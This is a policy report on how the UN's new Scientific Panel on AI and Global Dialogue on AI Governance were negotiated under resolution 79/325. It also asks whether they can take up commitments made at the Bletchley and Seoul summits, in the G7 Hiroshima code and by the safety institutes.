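# The UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI: can they take up commitments made by summits, the G7 and safety institutes?

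## Club-made AI commitments and the two bodies the UN agreed to create

The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the Panel") and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance ("the Dialogue") on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325. The Panel has 40 members, who write a yearly report summarising existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern AI. Member states had agreed to set up both bodies in September 2024, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary from a civil-society project on digital policy.

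Most commitments on the most capable AI systems predate the Panel and the Dialogue. Between October 2023 and November 2024, four groups each agreed their own texts: the invitees of a summit in England, the G7 governments, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul, and ten government testing offices. None of these texts is legally binding, and most UN members had no part in writing them. Because these smaller groups have already worked on the subjects the Panel and the Dialogue will take up, much of the two bodies' value depends on what they can do with the groups' results.

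### Clubs and the frontier

In this report, a club is a group of states, companies or institutes that chooses its own members and agrees on AI commitments among them. The G7 is a club, and so is the group invited to an AI summit. A club output is anything such a group produces, such as a declaration, scientific report, code of conduct, test method or reporting scheme.

A dozen governments with technical staff can agree on a testing method faster than 193 can, and the companies that build the models are more likely to take part in a smaller group. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a policy brief from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) concede that the G7 and the OECD (the organisation of mostly rich economies that does much of the G7's technical work) can move faster on technical standards. But they argue that rules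 made through "club arrangements" would reflect the power of a narrow pool of AI actors, and that only the UN can bring every state together with the companies and the people whom AI affects.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, brought the phrase into diplomacy. Its definition covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day, and includes some narrow systems that could cause comparable harm. The companies that made the Seoul commitments six months later used nearly the same definition but left out the narrow systems. Neither definition includes a numerical threshold, such as an amount of computing power or a test score. The definitions therefore don't need to be amended as the technology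 advances, but an outsider can't tell from the text alone which models they cover.

### What the clubs produced

The Bletchley Declaration came out of the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK held on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union joined it, including the United States and China, and New Zealand followed in October 2024. The signatories accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies in light of them, with better metrics, testing tools and public-sector expertise, and more openness from developers.

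The Declaration is not legally binding. Governments "resolve", "affirm" and "encourage", and each remains free to regulate according to its national circumstances. The Declaration sets no deadline, creates no secretariat and does not require governments to report back. It mentions the UN only once, in connection with the Sustainable Development Goals, although the signatories did resolve to "sustain an inclusive global dialogue that engages existing international fora". The Declaration led to further summits and an international scientific report on AI risk.

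At the second summit, in Seoul, companies made the promises. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen developers had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, France's Mistral AI, Abu Dhabi's G42, South Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, as the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI policy documents. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The framework has to contain thresholds, meaning the points at which a severe risk from a model would become intolerable unless the company reduced it. The company then has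 to explain:

- how it arrived at the thresholds, with examples of situations that would cross them;
- which safeguards will keep its models below them;
- what it will do if a model reaches one anyway.

The company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can reduce the risk enough.

That is the strictest promise in any of the club-made commitments, and the companies enforce it themselves. They call their commitments voluntary. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed one. It may later change its approach if it publicly explains why. It may also withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, though it should still share them with trusted parties such as its home government.

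METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve of the twenty companies that had by then signed the Seoul commitments had published frontier safety policies. At the end of 2025, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still had none from the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), Mistral AI, Inflection AI or Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the twelve policies and found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would decide or to check afterwards whether it had kept its word. The median score was about 18 per cent, and a company that adopted the best practice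 of each of its peers would have scored 54 per cent. Any UN body that wanted to take up the Seoul commitments would first have to decide whether to start from what the companies promised or from what they have done since.

The G7's code of conduct came earlier and covers a wider range of developers. It dates from 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened (European Commission, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems*, 2023). "Hiroshima" refers to Japan's G7 presidency that year. The full text, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, lists eleven actions for any organisation that develops advanced AI, whether a company, a university or a public agency. Under the code, organisations should test models before and after release, publish reports on what the models can and cannot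 do, share information about incidents, protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and help users recognise AI-generated content. The risks to test for include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

The G7 governments describe all this as "voluntary guidance" for use while they develop "more enduring and/or detailed" rules, and they let jurisdictions implement it in different ways. The code is distinctive because it came with a promise to build tools for monitoring it, which the OECD did at the G7's request. On 7 February 2025 the OECD opened a standard questionnaire in which organisations describe how they follow the code, and the first round drew 25 reports, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. A simpler second version, with particular attention to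 small and medium-sized firms, came out on 28 May 2026. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it. By late November 2026 the public list had 35 reports dated that year.

The list includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as a preparatory school in South Korea, but no organisation from China has ever filed a report. Mistral AI pledged in May 2026 to report but had not appeared on the list by November. The OECD doesn't review or verify submissions, and it states that recognition under the scheme neither endorses a company's practices nor certifies that the company complies with the code. The framework therefore gives outsiders comparable self-descriptions, which are useful to a regulator with no other source but fall well short of monitoring.

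The safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models, form a different kind of club. Ten of them founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their *Mission Statement* (2024) sets out plans to work together on research, testing methods, interpreting test results and including countries at every level of development, but most of this work is to be done only "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The members took on no legal duties, and the network gives them no power to make a company hand over a model.

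In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the British press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its membership did not change. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test other people's models. It covers how to define a test's purpose and choose benchmarks to match, how to keep results comparable when evaluators run models under different settings, how to bring out a model's full ability so that poor prompting doesn't lead evaluators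 to underestimate it, and how to log and debug the work. It is probably the easiest club output for others to adopt, since a testing lab in Nairobi or Brasília can follow it without anyone's permission.

The last of the five outputs is a book-length scientific review, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Governments agreed at Bletchley to commission it as a shared account of the evidence on frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, chairs it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, followed by the first full report in January 2025 and a second edition in 2026. About 100 experts worked on the first full report, which covers what general-purpose AI can do, which risks come with it, and which techniques reduce those risks. It makes no policy recommendations.

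An advisory panel with members from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN assists the chair. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice on the panel and its procedures, explains that the countries are drawn from those invited to the Bletchley summit. Under the procedures, the writers must acknowledge where experts disagree and why, and they can note dissenting views in the text. The UK government says that neither industry nor any government influenced the content. But it commissioned the report and houses the secretariat in its own safety institute, so a sceptical state outside the club must rely mainly on the UK's assurance and the published procedures. The UK has agreed to provide the secretariat only until participating countries find a "suitable long-term international home" for the report. Nobody had promised the UN that role. But once the General Assembly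 had created its own panel to write a yearly synthesis of AI research, there were two reports that covered overlapping subjects and made no recommendations.

The UN's options for each of the five outputs depend partly on who, if anyone, made a promise. States agreed to the Bletchley declaration, so UN members could repeat its wording in their own names. The Seoul commitments were made by companies, which have no vote in the General Assembly. States could call on companies to honour them, including firms that never signed, but they can't make the promise on the companies' behalf. The G7 code involves both groups, since governments wrote it as advice to developers. The test guidance and the Safety Report offer methods and findings that the UN could use, but they contain no promises for it to adopt.

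### How the UN came to want its own bodies

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020 and convened it on 26 October 2023, within a week of both the Hiroshima code and the Bletchley summit. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, he chose 39 members from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominations, and they served for twelve months in their personal capacity.

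The members' final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), contains the figure that diplomats and think tanks have quoted ever since. The advisers took seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN and checked which countries had taken part in each:

- the OECD's AI principles and the G20's, both from 2019;
- the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention;
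- a 2022 ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI;
- a 2023 statement by G7 ministers;
- the Bletchley Declaration;
- the ministerial statement from Seoul.

Seven countries were party to all seven, and 118 countries were party to none. Another 44 had joined only one or two.

| UN regional group | Countries party to none of the seven | Countries in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 29 |
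| Eastern Europe | 1 | 23 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 |
| Africa | 48 | 54 |

All seven G7 members have a full score, and no other country could have one, because one of the seven initiatives is a G7 statement that only they could join. The advisers also left out regional initiatives and the UN's own texts, such as the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, so a country with a zero may still have signed something about AI. The sample stops in mid-2024, and Camelli and de Mooij were repeating that same count when they cited the 118 in January 2026. These limits do not change the regional pattern. Nearly nine in ten African states took part in none of the seven initiatives, while every Western state took part in at least one. A different choice of initiatives would change the totals, but it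 is hard to think of a reasonable choice that would reverse this pattern.

The advisers saw this as a problem of effectiveness as well as fairness. They argued that because AI systems cross borders, incidents and races to the bottom on safety will too, and rules that cover only part of the world will fail to contain them. They wrote by majority consensus, and no member was expected to back every line. Their first recommendation was an international scientific panel that would survey AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties each year, publish quarterly digests on neglected uses of AI for development, and write extra reports when new risks or gaps in governance appeared. The second was a twice-yearly policy dialogue where states would share good practice, voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents and discuss the panel's findings. The advisers modelled this arrangement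 on climate policy, where reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change inform the yearly UN climate conference.

The United Nations advisers wrote that the new panel should partner with research efforts at the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, and that its risk assessments could draw on other research initiatives. The UN would add a "safe harbour" for researchers from countries and companies that might otherwise never work together.

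In 2024, before the advisers finished, member states adopted two resolutions on AI in the General Assembly, both without a vote. The United States led the drafting of resolution 78/265, "Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development", adopted in March. China led on resolution 78/311, "Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence", adopted in July. Judging by their titles, member states agreed more on development and access to the technology than on the severe risks that were the focus of the summits. The two rivals had each shown that they could win the whole membership's support for a text on AI, at least one of this kind.

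States agreed to create the new bodies that September in the Global Digital Compact ("the Compact"), a set of commitments on digital cooperation annexed to the Pact for the Future. They agreed to establish a multidisciplinary scientific panel within the UN, with balanced geographical representation, to make evidence-based assessments of AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. They also agreed to start a global dialogue on AI governance, open to governments and all relevant stakeholders, alongside existing UN meetings.

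Under the Compact, the Panel is to draw on existing national, regional and international initiatives and research networks. This gives it good grounds to use the Safety Report or the institutes' test results as sources. However, the Compact does not specify which initiatives deserve attention, and it provides for using them in scientific assessment, not for adopting their rules. Its commitment on the Dialogue does not mention existing initiatives. Eleven months of further work followed before resolution 79/325 gave both bodies their terms of reference.

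General Assembly resolutions on a subject like AI do not bind states. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can make binding decisions on certain internal matters, such as the budget and the creation of its own subsidiary bodies, but on policy it can only recommend. It could therefore create the Panel, but it cannot oblige a government to act on the Panel's findings or a company to open a model for inspection. The Compact itself is also non-binding. When the UN takes up a club's text, the text remains non-binding but can gain wider support. Governments that had no say in the original may endorse it, and legislators, regulators and procurement offices in those countries can then cite it.

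### Five levels of uptake

"Uptake" here means what a UN body does with a club output, from mentioning it in a footnote to formally endorsing it. A phrase such as "the UN has recognised the Hiroshima code" could mean either. The scale below separates the possibilities. It was created for this reference, the UN does not use it, and its examples are hypothetical.

| Level | What happens | Example |
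|---|---|---|
| 1. Cited as evidence | The Panel uses a club output as a source | The Panel cites the International AI Safety Report for a finding on AI-assisted hacking |
| 2. Discussed | Participants raise a club output at the Dialogue | A minister urges other countries' companies to join the OECD's reporting framework |
| 3. Recorded in a summary | The two Co-Chairs of a Dialogue mention it in their account of the meeting | The Co-Chairs note that several delegations asked for training in the safety institutes' test methods |
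| 4. Written into a text agreed by states | States accept wording that names a club output or reproduces its substance | States agree that frontier developers should publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds |
| 5. Endorsed by the General Assembly | The Assembly approves a club output in a resolution | The Assembly endorses the Hiroshima code and invites developers everywhere to follow it |

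The largest step is from level 3 to level 4, because level 4 requires a text that states agree on. Before that, no state has to agree. The Panel's forty experts can cite a report because they find it sound, any speaker can bring up a code, and the Co-Chairs write their summary on their own responsibility. When states have to agree on a text, a government that dislikes the G7, or that sees frontier safety as a rich country's worry, can hold out for different wording. Level 4 is most likely to be reached in the "common understandings", a text on priority areas for AI governance that states are to agree on in consultations under the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027.

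An output can skip levels. States could write a threshold rule into an agreed text even if the Panel had never cited the Seoul commitments, and they might prefer to leave the source out. A lower level can also bring more influence than a higher one. If the Panel reports that outsiders cannot check most safety frameworks, a regulator may act on that finding sooner than on a paragraph of agreed principles.

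Commitments can also lose content when the UN takes them up. At Seoul, companies promised to stop development altogether if they could not keep a severe risk below their threshold. The UN's 193 member governments might well agree to "encourage responsible practices by developers" and cite Seoul. That would count as level 4, even though the text would omit the promise to stop, the only clause that could ever require a company to give anything up.

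## How the mandates were negotiated up to August 2025

The Compact provided for the Panel and the Dialogue but left open who would choose the Panel's members, what they would write, and whether governments would negotiate anything at the Dialogue. In November 2024 the President of the General Assembly, Philémon Yang, assigned these questions to the UN ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica, Héctor Gómez and Maritza Chan, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (Spanish Foreign Ministry, 2025). As co-facilitators, the two ambassadors consulted governments, wrote a draft resolution and revised it four times. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* dates the first consultation to 17 January 2025 and the fourth revision to 17 July. Delegations went through the first draft five times before the co-facilitators revised it.

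Most developing countries negotiated together as the Group of 77 and China, a bloc that now represents 134 countries. Iraq read out the bloc's statements and Kenya negotiated on its behalf, as the Group of 77 (2025) noted in its closing statement. Tony Oweke, who represented the bloc in UN negotiations on AI, described the talks in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published in June 2026 by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank he had since joined. He was a party to the dispute, so his account has to be checked against the drafts and governments' statements from the time.

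### The drafts compared

The first full text, the "zero draft" of 19 March, had 23 operative paragraphs (the numbered paragraphs that contain a resolution's decisions). The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) reproduced them beside its own comments. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* summarises the first revision, rev1. The United Nations' rev2, rev3 and rev4 are all titled *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*. The last column describes resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

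| Clause | Zero draft (19 March) | Rev1 (15 May) | Rev2 (4 June) | Rev3 (24 June) | Rev4 (17 July) | Adopted text (26 August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Not in the operative paragraphs | Not in CADE's summary | Added: the Compact concerns the non-military domain | Tightened: the resolution "focuses on" that domain | Tightened: limits the activities of both bodies to it | Same as rev4 |
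| Risk and safety | Panel assesses risks and capabilities; no safety theme for the Dialogue | "Capabilities" cut; "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI added to the Dialogue | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Existing initiatives | Synergies with AI initiatives at the UN | Existing capacity-building programmes only | Cut | Added for capacity-building: UN and multi-stakeholder mechanisms | Same | Same |
| Panel's products | Annual report, technical briefs, other timely outputs | Annual "policy-relevant" report, thematic briefs | Weakened: report also "non-prescriptive" | Same | Same | Same |
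| Working groups | Yes, with invited outside experts | Not in CADE's summary | None | Added, with informal outside advice | Same | Same |
| Member selection | 20 appointed by the Secretary-General, 40 elected by the Assembly | 40, chosen by a separate committee | Committee cut; Secretary-General proposes a "closed list", Assembly appoints | "Closed" cut; at most two members per nationality | Nominations by states cut; limit applies to affiliation instead | Nominations by states restored; limit applies to both |
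| Secretariat | Three UN bodies named | Not in CADE's summary | Names cut; existing resources only | UN inter-agency group on AI added | Same | Same |
| Dialogue's themes | Development, human rights, culture, capacity-building, interoperability | Safety, transparency and human oversight added | Similar list in six points | Open-source software, data and models added | Same | Same |
| Negotiated outcome | None | Assembly declaration | Weakened: a chapter in the Compact's review | Strengthened: an Assembly resolution | Weakened: a declaration as input to the review | Weakened: "common understandings" |

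Rev2 made the biggest cut, reducing the text of rev1 to 11 operative paragraphs. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes that a lot of detail about both bodies was removed. Rev3 restored some of it, including the working groups. The adopted resolution has 12 operative paragraphs, about half as many as the zero draft.

### The limit to non-military AI

Over six weeks, successive drafts came to limit the Panel of forty scientists and the Dialogue to non-military AI. In rev2, the co-facilitators described the Compact's commitments as ones "to be undertaken in the non-military domain", but this wording did not limit the new bodies. Three weeks later, in rev3, they wrote that the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI and does not cover the development or use of AI for military purposes. Rev4 limited "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue"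 to the non-military domain, and the Assembly adopted this version.

The drafts don't record who asked for each change. At the adoption meeting, Russia drew attention to the clause, insisted on a strict reading, and argued that other bodies, chiefly the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, already deal with military AI. Its statement appears in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), an automatic transcript rather than an official record. Russia clearly wanted the limit, but other governments may have wanted it too, and Russia's support doesn't show that it proposed the clause.

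The human rights group Global Partners Digital objected early, warning in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (17 June 2025) that the limit could exclude "dual-use" systems, which have both civilian and military uses. The group read rev2 as already restricting the two bodies, but the restriction only appeared a month later, in rev4. The concern matters for frontier AI because the dangers that the clubs singled out, such as hacking and biological weapons, come from models built for civilian customers.

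### What the Panel would study

The Panel's proposed task was at its widest before any draft resolution appeared. On 28 February, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) brought together the proposals the co-facilitators had heard. Under that paper, the Panel would regularly assess AI's opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks, look ahead to future developments, and give early warnings about fast-moving technologies. It would also start its own research on what countries lacked to build and use AI.

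The early warnings were left out of the zero draft, although the Panel was still to produce "timely and adaptive outputs" that kept up with the field. The word "capabilities" was gone by rev1 and never came back. From then on, the subject was "opportunities, risks and impacts". The Panel can probably still examine what models can do, because judging the risk of AI-assisted hacking, for example, requires knowing how well AI hacks. But the UN text no longer lists the capabilities of general-purpose AI as a subject, and they are the first subject of the International AI Safety Report.

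Rev1 also confined the Panel to synthesising and analysing existing research. On 19 February the Group of 77 had asked that the Panel be able to commission studies to fill gaps in knowledge, particularly about developing countries. ICC objected that the zero draft's phrase "undertaking analysis" could be taken to include new research, and asked for a clear statement that the Panel would only gather and explain existing work. CCIA (2025), a trade association for computer, internet and telecommunications companies, also proposed that the Panel build on existing research. The final text is closer to the business groups' position than to the Group of 77's, though the drafts don't show whose arguments led to this.

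The restriction keeps the Panel small but makes it more dependent on outside evidence. If it can't run or commission tests of frontier models, it has to rely on those who can, mostly developers, safety institutes and specialist evaluators. This makes club outputs more useful to it as sources.

The bloc also wanted quarterly digests and special reports, much as the Secretary-General's advisers had recommended in 2024. Instead, the Panel will produce one annual report and any thematic briefs it considers necessary. According to CADE's summary, rev1 required only that the report be policy-relevant. In rev2 the co-facilitators added that it must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that it may inform policy choices but not recommend them.

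The Dialogue's agenda, by contrast, gained a safety theme during the negotiations. The zero draft covered development, human rights, cultural and linguistic diversity, shared practices and interoperability (rules that work together across borders), but not safety. Rev1 added "safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems", and the phrase stayed in the final text. States had already accepted those words in March 2024 in the title of resolution 78/265. They are broad enough to cover both a chatbot for farmers and a model that helps design a pathogen, and the resolution does not mention severe harm, risk thresholds or testing before release.

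### Whether governments would steer the Panel

The hardest dispute was over how much say governments should have in the Panel's work. In its opening position on 14 March, the Group of 77 proposed a structure like that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). It would have a plenary of government representatives and a bureau, or leadership group, elected by member states, while independent scientists would do the assessment in working groups. The bloc argued that a multi-tier structure would balance "political legitimacy and scientific credibility".

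The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), divide work between governments and experts in roughly the same way. According to Oweke's account for the Council on Foreign Relations, governments help define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. The experts weigh the evidence, write the reports and keep responsibility for the scientific conclusions. A plenary of all member states also sets the rules on conflicts of interest, how reports are prepared and who approves them.

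Findings that governments have approved are hard for them to dismiss, but approval takes time and lets each government bargain over the science. Oweke puts an IPCC assessment cycle at six to seven years and an IPBES cycle at three, and notes that approval at the IPCC has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. An AI report on the IPCC's schedule would describe models that companies had retired years earlier. The Panel has to report every year, which leaves far less time for review by scientists, let alone by governments.

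According to Oweke, the bloc argued for a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the Panel administrative and governance guidance, and for a greater role in nominating experts. He writes that the Global North "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". In its own statement of March 2025, however, the bloc asked for a plenary of governments and an elected bureau, which is much more than a tenuous link. Oweke may be describing a position the bloc adopted later, after it had made concessions.

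The second half fits what Western governments said when the Assembly adopted the resolution. The EU's representative said the Panel's scientific independence had been one of the EU's two priorities from the start. The UK insisted that members act independently of governments, and that the limit on members of one nationality gives no delegation "a role in designating members". The United States called the Panel an independent scientific process with non-binding results.

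The bloc came closest to an IPCC-style structure in rev1, which provided for a "Plenary on AI", a new subsidiary of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year, discuss the Panel's work and give it input. The Plenary would still have lacked the IPCC plenary's strongest power, the right to approve reports, since CADE's summary includes no such right. Rev2 dropped the Plenary and instead had the Panel brief the General Assembly once a year and hear governments' views. Rev3 increased this to as many as two briefings a year.

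Global Partners Digital reported in mid-June that the bloc had said it could not support rev2, and that it wanted member states to lead in governing AI and developing countries to get more help with their own laws and policies. Global Partners Digital itself opposed the draft for nearly the opposite reason. It thought the new way of choosing members depended too much on states, and it wanted a broader role for outside groups.

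### Choosing the members

The elements paper proposed an open call for nominations overseen by a selection committee. The bloc "strongly" rejected the committee on 14 March, and the zero draft omitted it five days later. Under that draft, the Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20 to run the work and control every output. The General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40 to assist it, with seats divided equally among the UN's regional groups.

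Rev1 reintroduced a committee to choose a single panel of 40. The new Plenary would elect half of the committee's 20 members from people nominated by states, and the Secretary-General would appoint the other half. In rev2 the co-facilitators dropped the committee again and adopted the method that was kept, in which the Secretary-General recommends 40 people and the Assembly appoints them. Rev2 called this a "closed list", which suggests that states were to accept or reject the slate as a whole, but the word "closed" had been removed by rev3.

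The provision on states' role in nominating candidates kept changing until the resolution was adopted. Under rev2 and rev3, the Secretary-General was to give "due consideration" to their nominations. Rev4 replaced this with a request that he take into account candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. The adopted text includes both. The restored wording was consistent with one of the priorities the bloc named when it accepted the resolution, "meaningful participation in nomination processes".

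Governments agreed more easily about companies' influence. Oweke reports wide support for protecting the Panel from large technology firms, which fund much of the research it has to assess. Rev2 encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, and rev3 required it. Rev4 allowed at most two members from the same affiliation, so no company could hold more than two of the 40 seats. The rule still allows company scientists on the Panel, and ICC had argued that the Panel needed them because much AI expertise is in the private sector.

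### The secretariat and its budget

Governments also wanted to limit the role of the UN bureaucracy. Under the zero draft, the Secretary-General would have set up a secretariat drawing on his own Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. From rev2 on, he was only to "facilitate" suitable support within existing resources, and no office or agency had a named role. Rev3 added a mention of the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, in which UN organisations coordinate their AI work.

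Oweke's explanation is that UN organisations compete for shrinking donor funds, and that some lobbied governments for positions that would strengthen their mandates. Member states were unwilling to give the job to the digital technology office alone. They wanted UN staff to handle logistics and administration, with no say over the Panel's methods or conclusions. The drafts match his account of the outcome, since all three named organisations were removed from the text, but he is the only source for the lobbying.

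The budget was small and incomplete. Just before the Assembly adopted the resolution, a UN official estimated the costs that could be calculated at $12,800 for 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 for each later year. These figures excluded travel for members and participants, which donors were expected to fund, and many meetings whose costs the official could not yet estimate. The UK regretted that states were deciding without a full account of the costs. In March, the bloc had asked for full transparency about funding, and from rev3 on, the text required donors' contributions to be public.

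### What the Dialogue would produce

The clause on what governments would agree at the Dialogue changed with every draft. In February the bloc asked for a government track on regulation, voluntary commitments and standards, with a separate track for companies, academics and civil society. It wanted the Dialogue to lead to "policy recommendations, shared governance frameworks, and international cooperation mechanisms". The elements paper provided only for non-binding outputs, and the zero draft provided only for a summary by the two Co-Chairs.

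ICC welcomed the lack of binding outcomes because it thought the Dialogue could then concentrate on sharing practices, whereas negotiating a text would draw delegates into arguments about wording. Global Partners Digital, which shared few other positions with big business on the mandates, also wanted the Dialogue to avoid outcomes negotiated only by states.

Rev1 would have given the bloc much of what it wanted. In years when the Dialogue met in New York, its Co-Chairs would consult on a declaration on AI governance for the General Assembly to adopt. Rev2 reduced this to a chapter on AI in the planned review of the Compact. Rev3 raised it again to a full Assembly resolution, to be adopted before the review. Under rev4, states would negotiate a declaration of "common understandings on priority areas", which would feed into the review. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific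 Panel on AI* describes this as the main substantive change in that draft.

The adopted text kept the common understandings but removed the word "declaration". It also replaced "negotiations" with "consultations" and moved responsibility for them from the co-facilitators of the review to the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue. States still have to agree on something, but its form is less certain and its status is lower than in rev3.

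Under rev4, the declaration was to be "open to the endorsement of all relevant stakeholders", so companies such as Anthropic, Naver or Zhipu could have endorsed it alongside governments and made their own promises within a UN process. Under the adopted resolution, other stakeholders may only contribute to the consultations.

### Frontier AI, the summits and the G7 in the talks

None of the texts from rev2 to the adopted resolution mentions frontier AI, the G7, the OECD, the safety institutes or the series of summits that began at Bletchley. The zero draft's operative paragraphs and CADE's summary of rev1 do not mention them either. The only summit the later texts mention is AI for Good, the ITU's annual conference in Geneva, which is the venue for the Dialogue in 2026.

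ICC, a business federation, proposed that the Panel gather and condense existing findings from other organisations, such as the OECD and the safety institutes. It wanted the Dialogue to seek synergies with work outside the UN, including that of the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. It also asked how the Dialogue would build on the summits in the UK, South Korea, France and India, and whether it was meant to complement or replace them. The resolution doesn't answer that last question. States didn't have to respond to its comments, and none of these references entered the later drafts.

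An academic proposal also came close to a frontier focus. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a white paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, suggested a working group on AI capabilities and risks as part of a structure with a council of 40 states. The zero draft allowed the Panel's experts to set up working groups but left the choice of subjects to them.

Among governments, the bloc came closest to addressing the subject. Its February list of possible topics included mapping current AI capabilities, identifying breakthroughs and studying the "potential risks of emerging systems". That last topic was the only one listed under risks, while five were listed under opportunities. The bloc also asked for a government track on "voluntary commitments" but didn't specify whose, though the companies' promises at Seoul would fit.

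Resistance to such a reference is harder to find. On 14 March the Group of 77 asked that both bodies keep their focus on sustainable development, which would leave less room for frontier risks. In the same statement it "strongly" rejected a Dialogue that combined existing meetings and forums, but its objection concerned other AI initiatives within the UN system, not the G7 or the summits. Its first statement, on 17 January, was mostly about the digital divide in infrastructure, connectivity and skills. For many of its members these are the urgent problems, regardless of any dispute about clubs.

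The wording most useful to the summits, the G7 and the safety institutes was dropped early. Under the elements paper, the Panel was to draw on existing national, regional and international initiatives, as the Compact already provided, and the Dialogue was to "build on other existing multilateral or regional AI governance processes", which would have included the G7's Hiroshima process. The zero draft, three weeks later, omitted both phrases from its operative paragraphs and had the Dialogue seek synergies only with AI initiatives "at the United Nations". That provision was gone by rev2. The published statements don't explain these changes. A delegation may have objected in one of the informal readings, or the co-facilitators may have thought it unnecessary to repeat the Compact.

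After the adoption, Vidisha Mishra of a Berlin think tank and Nicole Manger of the German foreign ministry, who wrote in a personal capacity, proposed the connection that the negotiators had left out. In *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2025), they suggested that the Panel could draw on the AI Safety Reports and called for the growing series of summits to be streamlined into the UN process. They also observed that the resolution leaves its links with regional and national frameworks open.

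### A short text and a qualified consensus

Oweke argues that governments adopted a short, "vague" resolution out of political expediency because they could not agree on an extensive set of principles for the Panel. The resolution doesn't settle who writes the Panel's rules of procedure or how. Mishra and Manger, by contrast, praise the text for its unusual detail. Both have a point. The resolution is precise about numbers, dates, venues and the balance between developed and developing countries, but it contains very little on how the 40 members should work, the issue on which the argument over government influence had been fiercest. The drafts support Oweke on this point, since the zero draft and rev1 had long passages on committees and their powers, most of which were gone in rev2.

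The President of the General Assembly submitted the final draft on 18 August as document A/79/L.118, according to the UN General Assembly's library record. The resolution is easy to confuse with resolution 78/265, which the United States had led on the year before, but the United States did not table this one.

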